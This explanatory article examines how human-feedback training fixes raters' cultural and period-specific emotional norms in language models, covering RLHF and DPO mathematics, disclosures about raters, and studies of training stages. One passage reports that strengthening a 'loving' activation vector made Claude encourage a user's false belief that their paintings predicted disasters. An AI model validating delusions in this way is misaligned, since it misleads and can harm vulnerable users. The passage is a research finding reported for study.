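# Emotional norms fixed by human feedback in language models, and how to update them

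## How human feedback shapes a model's emotional manner

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a recognisable emotional manner. They offer condolences, congratulate users on good news, and tell angry users that their anger is understandable or that it may be misplaced. Part of this manner comes from a late phase of training in which people called raters judge the model's responses, and developers adjust the model towards the ones the raters liked. The raters live in particular countries and work during a limited time, the annotation period. They bring their emotional norms, which are shared expectations about what to feel or show in a given situation. The finished model then answers people in other countries, and sometimes in later years.

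A model's emotional manner can therefore fail to match its users' norms, either because their culture differs from the raters' or because norms have changed since the raters gave their feedback. Researchers have much stronger evidence of cultural mismatch than of models becoming outdated, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

### One message, two replies

Suppose a user writes, "My father died on Tuesday. I keep picking up the phone to call him." One reply expresses sympathy and then offers comfort, saying that the memories will stay and in time will help. Another focuses on the loss, saying that nothing anyone writes can make it lighter and that of course it hurts. Both are kind, and a rater who has to choose between them will probably do so quickly, by a standard they have never had to put into words.

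The two replies follow the wording of real sympathy cards. Santa Clara Magazine's *The Heart of Compassion* gives "Memories will bring comfort" as a typical American line and "Words will not lighten a heavy heart" as a German one. *Ideal affect in daily life* (Tsai, 2017) describes pictures of living flowers on North American cards and shrivelled leaves on German ones.

Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014), in *Focusing on the negative*, linked this contrast to how much people want to avoid negative feelings. According to Stanford News (2015), they ran four studies with 525 American and German students and found that the wish to avoid negative emotion influenced expressions of sympathy more than how bad people felt. In one experiment, participants picked a card for an acquaintance whose father had just died. Across cultures, those in a "push negative away" condition chose cards with negative content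 less often than those in a "pull negative closer" condition. This suggests that the wish to avoid bad feelings partly causes the contrast.

*What constitutes a compassionate response?* (2021) examined which sympathy cards recipients find comforting, which may differ from the cards people send. In a review of this line of research, Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues (2025), in *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, report that Americans consider cards about the positive more compassionate, while Germans consider cards about the negative more compassionate. In their own study, they had Mexican and American participants select the images that most resembled a compassionate face, then combined the selections. The Mexican composite showed more sadness and less happiness than the American one. In earlier research, Ecuadorians' compassionate face showed positive and negative feeling about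 equally. A model with a single default reply to bereavement can match only some of these expectations.

Raters from different decades might disagree as well, but there is less evidence for this. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026) notes that Hallmark introduced sympathy cards for pets in the 1980s, as more people came to see pets as family members who deserve mourning. With "my dog" in place of "my father", a rater from 1965 might have found a solemn condolence excessive, while a rater today would find its absence cold. This is a guess based on one range of greeting cards, and it compares raters decades apart, whereas people may use a model within months or a few years of the annotation period.

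Whatever their country or decade, raters also usually judge replies to somebody else's grief. In *Consoling the Bereaved* (Calderwood and Alberton, 2022), parents whose child had died described "stupid" or "insensitive" things that people had said to them. The researchers then analysed 170 sympathy cards for messages that might encourage such remarks, and found talk of "healing" and suggestions that the sad time should last only a few days. The connection between the cards and the remarks is tentative, since very little in the cards resembled the advice that the parents had objected to. Still, people who want to console can misjudge what consoles, and raters may do the same.

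### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. A base model might continue the message about the father as a novel, a forum thread or a letter. Everything developers do after this initial training is post-training. It usually starts with example answers that show the model how an assistant responds. Whoever writes an example condolence sets an emotional tone before any rater compares answers.

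In the next stage, preference training, the model learns to produce the responses that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) divides it into collecting feedback, training a reward model, and optimising the language model against that reward model. Feedback can be labels, corrections or written comments, but often it is a paired comparison, in which a rater reads a message and two replies and picks the better reply. The choice alone does not record the rater's reason. Someone may have chosen the reply about memories for its warmth, or because it was shorter.

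The reward model learns from these picks to score any reply to any message. The usual bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same message, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the comparisons.

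Suppose raters who disagree along cultural lines compare the two condolences 100 times. Raters in one country make 80 of the comparisons and pick the comforting reply 80% of the time. Raters elsewhere make the other 20 and pick it 30% of the time. The comforting reply wins 64 + 6 = 70 comparisons, so the best-fitting score difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in its favour. If the raters elsewhere had made all the comparisons, the difference would have been about 0.85 in favour of the other reply. The formula has no term for who judged or when, so unless developers add that information, the reward model can't distinguish disagreement between two populations from indecision within one.

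In the optimisation step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, typically the model as it stood after the example answers. They maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a message, y a reply, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for replies have come apart, and β sets how heavily the distance counts. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of reply that raters saw. Without it, training can find odd text that scores well and that no rater would choose, such as a condolence stuffed with endearments. The penalty also has a consequence for emotional manner. The finished model is a compromise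 between the raters' preferences and the habits it started with, so a soothing tone may be older than the comparisons, although optimisation can also enlarge a modest majority preference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the probability of a reply is proportional to

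π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Solving this for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the message

Two replies to the same message share that last term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

Every quantity here is a probability computed by the language models, so developers can fit the model to the comparisons directly, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, because it uses the same comparisons and formula as reward-model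 training.

González Barman and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an imagined story-writing model whose raters judge creativity, coherence and emotional impact. The model would learn to write stories that appeal to those raters, and its range might narrow. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not train a model to test it.

### Feeling rules, display rules, emotional regimes and ideal affect

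One concept for what a rater brings to a comparison is the *feeling rule*, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced in 1979. Feeling rules are shared norms about what a person ought to feel in a situation. *Emotion Regulation and Emotion Work* explains that they cover an emotion's intensity, direction, duration and object. A card implying that sadness should pass within days expresses a feeling rule about duration, and a chatbot that mentions healing on the third day after a death follows much the same rule.

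*Display rules* are norms for which emotions people show, whatever they feel. *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules* (Matsumoto, 1990) recounts the classic example, a 1972 experiment by the psychologist Wallace Friesen in which American and Japanese participants watched a stressful film. Both groups showed the same signs of disgust, fear and distress when they watched alone, but the Japanese participants smiled to mask their negative feelings when an experimenter was in the room. Matsumoto then asked 42 American and 45 Japanese students how appropriate it was to show each of six emotions in eight situations, such as being alone, with family, or with people of higher status. The answers generally supported the theory that display rules depend on how a culture treats insiders, outsiders and rank.

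Some of these rules are widely shared. *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008), a survey of more than 5,000 people in 32 countries, found that people everywhere endorse more expression towards their own group than towards outsiders. But a chatbot is not obviously family, an acquaintance or a subordinate, so two raters who share every display rule could still disagree about which one applies.

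Emotion Researcher's *Old and New in the History of Emotions* explains the historian William Reddy's term *emotional regime* as the expressions of feeling that those in power mandate, explicitly or implicitly. Reddy's main case is the French Revolution, whose leaders came to demand visible proof of love for the country and hatred of its enemies. After Robespierre's fall, open displays of feeling in politics aroused suspicion. With language models, the nearest equivalent to those in power is the company that hires the raters and writes their instructions.

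Jeanne Tsai uses the term *ideal affect* for the emotional states that people want to feel, as distinct from those they do feel. European Americans typically want excited states, such as enthusiasm, more than Hong Kong Chinese do, and calm states less. Tsai argues that culture shapes these ideals more than it shapes actual feelings. Her review also reports that European Americans respond more favourably than Hong Kong Chinese to physicians who emphasise excitement over calm. If the same holds for chatbots, a reply full of exclamation marks could please one user and tire another, even when both are equally happy about the news they shared.

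### The hypothesis in four links

The idea that human feedback fixes emotional norms in a model is a chain of four claims:

1. Emotional norms differ between cultures and between periods.
2. Raters' judgments carry the norms of their own culture and period.
3. Training on those judgments fixes the norms in the model.
4. The model stays in use where, or when, people's norms are different.

Researchers can test each of these separately, and any one could be false even if the others are true. The work on sympathy cards and ideal affect is good evidence that norms differ between cultures, but it does not establish that raters apply those norms at work. Developers often give raters written instructions, and a German rater whose instructions ask for an uplifting tone may reward the reply about memories without finding it comforting.

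Finding emotional norms in a finished model doesn't show that human feedback put them there. In *Feeling Rules in Language Models*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,320 short scenes set in places such as courtrooms, hospitals and welfare offices, and asked whether the feeling in each was appropriate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 24.5% of the feelings inappropriate, while Meta's Llama 3.3 judged 62.1% inappropriate. But the researchers asked for the typical social judgment in each setting, so the answers may reflect how a model represents other people's norms more than its own manner. The models also differ in base training as well as raters, so feedback may not explain the gap. Fan and colleagues say that RLHF can encode emotional norms, but they did not design their experiment to show that it did.

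The last claim is easy to satisfy across cultures, because a chatbot available worldwide meets people with other norms on the day of its release. It is much harder to satisfy across time, because the responses people prefer have to change while the developer keeps the old model in service. González Barman and colleagues count quick updates from user feedback among the advantages of RLHF, and frequent updates would leave less time for this preference drift. Some norms may also change slowly. Tsai and colleagues surveyed students in ten nations about their ideal affect (the emotions they want to feel) and, almost eight years later, coded the smiles in legislators' official photographs. Legislators had more excited smiles in the nations where students had valued excitement more. Eight years is longer than ChatGPT has existed, though the result would look the same if all ten nations had shifted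 together.

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, are static during ordinary conversation, but instructions can change its replies. A user who adds "please don't try to cheer me up" can get a different condolence from the same weights, and a company can place standing instructions ahead of every conversation. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for people. Explicit norms, which a person can state, operate in the context of the moment, while implicit norms settle into long-term memory and guide most behaviour automatically. The theory covers human conduct and gives no evidence about chatbots, but the comparison is useful. A prompt can override a model's emotional template, a descriptive label for its habitual emotional response to a kind of situation. Without such a prompt the user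 gets the template, and few people who write about a death in the family will begin with instructions about tone.

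## Establishing whose emotional judgments the feedback records, and from when

Anyone who claims that a model comforts people by the norms of American raters in 2021 has to establish that its raters were American and worked in 2021. This can be harder than studying the model, because developers publish little about the people who compared the responses. Even with a full record of the raters, a single choice may not express a norm that the rater holds for long, or at all.

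### What an auditor needs to know

Anyone tracing a model's emotional norms to their source needs the start and end dates of the annotation period and ideally a timestamp for every label. Without dates, they cannot tell whether norms have changed since the raters gave their feedback. To study cultural mismatch, they also need the raters' languages, nationalities and countries of residence, since the last two can differ. A rater who judges condolences in a second language may apply norms learned along with that language.

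A company that hires only raters who agree with its staff may record its staff's norms, whatever the raters' nationality. Instructions can have a similar effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short vehicle trips in a simple game. Training participants to judge by a particular rule brought their choices close to that rule, although the game's rewards stayed the same. Changing only the wording of the question influenced choices less reliably. The task did not involve emotion, but the results show that people's choices can depend on how they are asked to choose.

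Rater identifiers, even anonymous ones, show whether a few people supplied most of the labels and whether individuals contradict themselves. Disagreement figures help show whether a 70% majority masks a split between two groups of raters. Working conditions, such as pay, hours and exposure to distressing material, may affect what people reward. The auditor also has to check that the raters are people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, a family of publicly available models. Tracing Tülu's norms therefore requires finding out who rated GPT-4o's responses.

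*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 described their annotators, counts age, gender, origin, residence or education as reported only if a paper gives actual values. If the values are missing, the researchers may still have collected them, but outsiders can't use them.

### Two records from 2022

Two papers from 2022 show how much of this record a developer can publish and how much it can leave out, though neither describes the raters behind today's models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* covers InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers an early Anthropic assistant. Both companies hired raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform. OpenAI also used the labelling company Scale AI, and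 Anthropic also used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

| Field | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Blank | Blank, except that the last stage took about five weeks |
| Countries | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American in a survey with 19 respondents | United States for Mechanical Turk workers; blank for Upwork workers |
| Languages | About 96% of the data in English; raters' first languages blank | Raters' first languages blank |
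| Recruitment | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | Workers whom Anthropic chose mainly for their conversation writing |
| Instructions | Published for the final evaluation | Published in excerpts |
| Rater identifiers | No link between labels and the anonymous survey | No link between labels and the anonymous survey |
| Disagreement | Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time | Raters agreed with researchers about 63% of the time |
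| Working conditions | 17 of 19 respondents thought their pay fair; rates and hours blank | Pay well above California's minimum wage; hours blank |

OpenAI's record of nationalities covers very few people. The percentages correspond to about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. More than half of the contractors did not respond, and the survey does not show how many comparisons each respondent made.

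OpenAI's screening test makes raters' nationality an even weaker guide to the norms in their feedback. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked responses and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. Researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, scored the written replies, and favoured candidates who reached roughly 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7. A Filipino rater who passed had shown they could match the researchers' judgments of what is upsetting and how to respond to it.

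OpenAI tested whether its reward models depended on particular raters. It split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy for raters inside and outside the training groups differed by only about three percentage points, so the raters seem to have judged much alike. But OpenAI formed the groups to hold similar amounts of data, so the result is weak evidence about differences between nationalities.

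The published instructions come from the final evaluation, when raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas raters who labelled the training data put helpfulness first. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions suggest asking which response the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant. That standard favours the pleasantness of a service worker. However, OpenAI changed its instructions over time, and the excerpt does not show what raters read when they made the training comparisons. Emotional conversation may also have been a small part of their work, since chat made up 8.4% of the prompts for the reward model, compared with 45.6% for generating text.

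Early in the project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Anthropic later sent its priority tasks to a group of around 30, 28 of whom answered its survey. Of those, 19 were white, 23 were between 25 and 44, and none was 55 or older. The published results don't include nationality. Anthropic had tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries, but informal spot-checks suggested that their data were considerably worse. Selecting people for their writing in English may also exclude some emotional norms, though Anthropic did not examine whether it did.

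Anthropic's instructions include an explicit emotional norm. When a user describes a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding", while a practical request calls for a concise answer. The instructions also call for the assistant to be polite and friendly at all times. A preference for warm replies in these data could therefore come from the instructions as well as from American culture. Still, Anthropic largely let raters define helpfulness for themselves and did not select them for agreement with its researchers. The 63% agreement between the two groups suggests that the raters did not simply reproduce the researchers' tastes.

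Dates alone would not have been enough to detect preference drift in this project. Anthropic updated its models about once a week during the last stage, and the mix of workers also changed over time. If workers had chosen warmer replies in the fifth week than in the first, the cause could have been new models or new workers.

### What developers disclose now

Gaps like these were common at the time. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that almost all the work on large language models used crowdworkers, and that the field often assumed people's preferences to be stable and universal. In at least 13 papers, the authors themselves also did tasks such as writing prompts or evaluating responses.

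More recent evidence suggests that AI companies have become less open overall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score in December 2025 was 40. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a significant fall from the year before. Part of the fall may be due to stricter requirements for several indicators. The score also covers topics such as environmental impact, so it is only a rough guide to what companies publish about raters.

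*Decoding Alignment* (2025) examines what Google disclosed about the raters for Gemini. Google wrote in its 2023 report on the model that it considered diversity in gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these included preference data. *Decoding Alignment* found only a general reference to best practices on how Google trained or screened raters, and no figure for the volume of preference data. Google has since released newer models, but the example shows that a statement about diversity can omit all the details an auditor needs. Fuller records are possible. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives the countries, pay range and exact instructions for 3,603 raters.

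### Why a label may not express a lasting norm

Even if a developer published everything, a label could be a poor guide to norms. The rater may have had no settled view, strain may have changed what the rater rewarded, or judgments may have become less consistent during the project.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two datasets. PRISM has people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms has people's scores for the harmfulness of prompts, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

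In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, both the prompt and the response were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. If the inconsistency had been random error around a shared view, the two halves should have had about the same average scores. Removing highly inconsistent raters also flipped the majority classification, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

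The finding doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 is unlikely to contradict themselves by 15 points, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. More than half of the PluriHarms observations also compared prompts that the researchers expected to differ in harm. On the pairs they considered equivalent, about 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve the reward model.

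They did not study condolences, but they list emotional support among the subjects on which raters may lack stable views. A rater who picks the comforting reply three times out of four may have a mild preference, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent. But the formula can't distinguish this rater from one who chooses based on the order of the replies. Repeating the questions would help separate the two, but it would not reveal whether raters interpret "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

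A more speculative explanation, from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, is that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. If strain shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction, collecting more labels will not average out the effect.

Suppose strained raters make a fraction f of the comparisons, and strain raises their probability of choosing the validating reply by δ. Across all comparisons, the probability of choosing that reply rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a reply that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. The best-fitting score difference rises from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. At the ideal solution of the training objective, the odds of that reply relative to its rival grow by a factor of e^(0.12/β), which is 3.3 if β is 0.1. These values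 are illustrative, since the size of any such effect in real preference data is unknown.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data that confirm it. The evidence that labelling work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material, and little direct evidence comes from preference ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only someone with a developer's private records could test it. The other four concern finished models. One of these is that the pattern should be strongest in replies about trauma or loneliness.

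The audit plan uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, and software would measure features such as how early validation appears and how much there is relative to advice. A planned pilot would check only whether these measurements work. A model might show the full pattern simply because its developer wanted an effusive assistant.

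Judgments can also become less consistent during a single project. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, while software recorded the time of every label. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart.

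This drop in agreement is not evidence that emotional norms changed. The same three students did all the labelling, and the seven main batches took only from March to May. Agreement had already fallen to 0.80 when the gap was between one minute and one hour, which is far too short for a culture to change. The statistic also measures agreement between the students, not whether any of them came to judge the same tweet differently. A change in norms would tend to move all three in the same direction, but their judgments diverged.

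The project's circumstances suggest more ordinary explanations. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. As tests and deadlines approached, the students spread their work over more days, and two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Most of the long gaps came in the late batches, so the study can't fully separate the effects of delay and fatigue. Students who worked at the same time may also have agreed more because they shared a setting and a frame of mind. An auditor who finds that preference labels differ between two years would need to rule out such effects before calling the difference preference drift.

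### What outsiders can infer from closed records

Outsiders can usually narrow down when feedback was collected. Raters can't compare responses before a model has written them, so the InstructGPT comparisons probably date from between 2020, when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, and March 2022, when it published the InstructGPT results. A current model's release date is the latest possible date for the feedback used to train that version. The earliest date is harder to determine because developers may reuse comparisons from previous models. A two-year range is somewhat useful for studying norms that change over decades, but it doesn't help much in detecting drift over months.

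Press reports about labelling companies can suggest where raters live and how they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk drew on such reports but found that they rarely reveal whether the people who label harmful content also rank responses. A company's published instructions can show what it asked raters to reward, if raters used those instructions during training.

Anyone can check which population's norms a model's replies resemble, but the resemblance does not identify the raters. A model that consoles people in an American style may have learned it from American raters, or from Filipino raters who passed a test of agreement with an American company's researchers. The style may also come from the instructions or the base model.

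## Finding which stage of training produced the emotional manner

If a model responds to every bereaved user by talking about comforting memories, it may have learned this from the novels and forums in the base model's training text, from the example answers, or from raters' comparisons. Only learning it from the comparisons would support the claim that preference training fixed the norm. Someone with copies of the model from each stage can find out when the habit appeared and rule out some of these sources.

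### Comparing copies of one model

The basic test is to send the same emotional messages to the base model, the model trained on example answers and the preference-trained model. The messages should cover different situations, such as a death, a promotion and a quarrel. The test should also include neutral requests, to show whether a change is specific to emotion. Each model should answer each message many times, because replies vary by chance. People who don't know which model wrote a reply can then score how much comfort, enthusiasm or advice it contains.

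Suppose 40% of the base model's replies to messages about bereavement offer comfort, compared with 75% after training on example answers and 78% after preference training. Then most of the change occurred during training on example answers, and preference training added little.

Outsiders can run this test only on models whose developers release the intermediate copies. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several available in autumn 2026, including OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tülu 3, for which GPT-4o supplied preference ratings.

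Base models complicate the comparison because they may continue a message instead of answering it. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) therefore gave every model the opening of a reply and scored only what the model wrote next. They were studying the models' own expressions of distress, which Google's Gemma often produces when users keep rejecting its answers. They took 20 frustrated replies from Gemma, cut them short, and had another model paraphrase the openings to reduce the influence of Gemma's style. The base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

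The three base models expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration, but the finished models differed. The finished Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations from neutral openings, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the finished Qwen and OLMo. This is good evidence that post-training changed how these models express emotion, and that it can push different families in opposite directions. However, the researchers compared only the base and finished models, so they couldn't separate the effects of training on example answers from those of preference training.

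Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, separated the training stages using a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. In 65 of their scenarios, a distressed user also faces a practical obstacle, and a good reply has to address both. The base model gave reassurance at the expense of practical help in 52.3% of these scenarios. The rate was unchanged after training on example answers, then fell to 13.8% after preference training with DPO. In another 35 scenarios, the user wanted only empathy, and the model failed if it offered unrequested solutions. Most of the improvement in these scenarios came during training on example answers.

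Two parts of one model's emotional manner therefore changed at different stages, so an auditor should not expect a single stage to explain the whole manner. Preference training reduced empty soothing that was already there, which is evidence against the simple account that raters teach models to soothe. However, the result comes from one model family and English scenarios, and two language models scored the replies. Elsewhere in the study, their scores agreed only moderately with those of outside human raters on how far reassurance had displaced help.

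### How a 70% majority can become near-unanimity

When a habit does appear at the preference stage, its strength in the finished model is a poor guide to how strongly raters favoured it. Take the earlier case in which raters prefer reply A to reply B 70% of the time, which gives a score gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At the exact optimum of the training objective, the odds of the two replies are

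π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the first factor is 1 and the odds are (7/3)^(1/β). With a penalty weight β of 1, the odds are 7 to 3, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the model writes the reply that 30% of raters preferred about once for every 4,780 times it writes the other.

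The same calculation for smaller majorities gives these shares for reply A, counting only the cases in which the model writes A or B:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

A finished model that almost always consoles in one style could have learned from raters who were fairly evenly divided over which style was better. If they divided by culture, the smaller group's norm could almost disappear from the model's replies even if no rater thought it was wrong.

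The optimum also depends on the starting model. Suppose that model writes B nine times as often as A. With β at 1, A's share at the optimum is only about 21%, even though the raters prefer A. With β at 0.1, the ratio of A to B is about 530 to 1.

These figures assume that the reward model learns the gap of 0.85 exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, often far from the optimum. Developers may also rescale the scores, which changes the effect of a given β. The calculation treats each pair of replies separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every message, so changing the odds for one pair affects others.

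In practice, changing β can even have the opposite effect to the one the formula predicts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, varied β while training models on replies that took opposite sides of political questions. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method for RLHF, a smaller β allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts, but with DPO it produced less change. One possible reason is that the first gradients in DPO are proportional to β, so a run with a small β may end long before it reaches its optimum. However, some training software rescales gradients, which would weaken this explanation.

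Liu, Xu and colleagues measured amplification directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They chose American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three base models on mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. They trained some models only on example answers and trained others further with DPO, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or both in either order.

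On questions that the training had covered, all five sequences produced models more lopsided than their training data. This was true even of the sequence that used only example answers, which involves no reward model and no β. In theory, a model that best fits a 70–30 mixture of example answers gives those answers 70% and 30% of the time. Part of the excess could have come from counting only each model's most probable answer, but the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities.

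Amplification therefore does not identify preference training as the stage responsible. Training sequences ending in GRPO amplified the imbalance least, and when models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the training mixture. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction but by less. These results all come from multiple-choice opinion questions, and a model has many more options when writing a condolence.

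### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Replies show what changed in a model's emotional manner, but little about how it changed. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character experiencing that emotion, which produced about 205,000 stories.

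The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token (a word or part of a word), and then across all the stories for an emotion. They subtracted the average for all emotions to isolate what was distinctive about each one. They also removed patterns that accounted for much of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations. The more closely the activations at some point in a text align with the "sad" vector, the more active that vector is.

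One experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues comes close to observing an emotional template. They wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those one would expect in the reply. One user had lost a job after fifteen years, another complained that the last answer was useless, a third was ignoring chest pains, and a fourth was delighted that honey never spoils. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was substantially more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. Activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the message did (0.59).

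*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, can identify the emotion in a story even when the story avoids naming it. So if a model's "loving" vector identifies love in a story, that alone doesn't show that the model represents emotions in a richer sense than a dictionary of associated words.

This criticism doesn't cover the experiments in which Anthropic's researchers changed the activations and watched the replies change. These show that the "loving" vector affects how Claude treats people, whatever the vector represents. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally disagreed politely. It encouraged the belief when the researchers strengthened the vector, and disagreed more bluntly when they weakened it.

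The researchers applied the same vectors to the base model and the finished model to study post-training. Just before replies, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active in the finished model than in the base model, while "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The replies changed in the same direction. When told that it was basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the finished model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

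The shift was nearly the same for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (correlation 0.90). This looks more like a general change of tone than a set of norms about what to feel in particular situations. If American raters had simply passed on a liking for excitement, the ideal that Tsai found among European Americans, the shift would probably have been different. But the study does not report who gave the feedback, or whether the shift came from example answers, preference training or some other part of post-training. It also assumes that each vector means the same thing in both copies.

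The loving manner may have originated in pretraining, the training that produces the base model. When a user described cutting off friends and family in favour of the chatbot, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both copies. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the model's emotion vectors largely come from pretraining, and that post-training changed when they become active.

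However, when asked about being retired, the base model described itself as an assistant created by Anthropic, so its training text probably included material about Claude or conversations with chatbots. If so, some of its manner could come from the raters of earlier models, whose preferences shaped chatbot replies that ended up in the training text. A habit found in a recent base model therefore doesn't necessarily come from ordinary human writing.

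### Why summaries lost their emotion

Preference training can also change a model's emotional manner in ways that don't reflect what raters like. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The variance in the summaries' sentiment scores was 30–40% lower after RLHF than after training on example answers alone, so fewer summaries were strongly positive or negative. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions more neutral.

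The researchers attribute most of this flattening to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, rather than to the reward model, which encodes the raters' preferences. If they are right, a flat emotional manner could be a side effect of the optimisation, and replacing the raters would not fix it.

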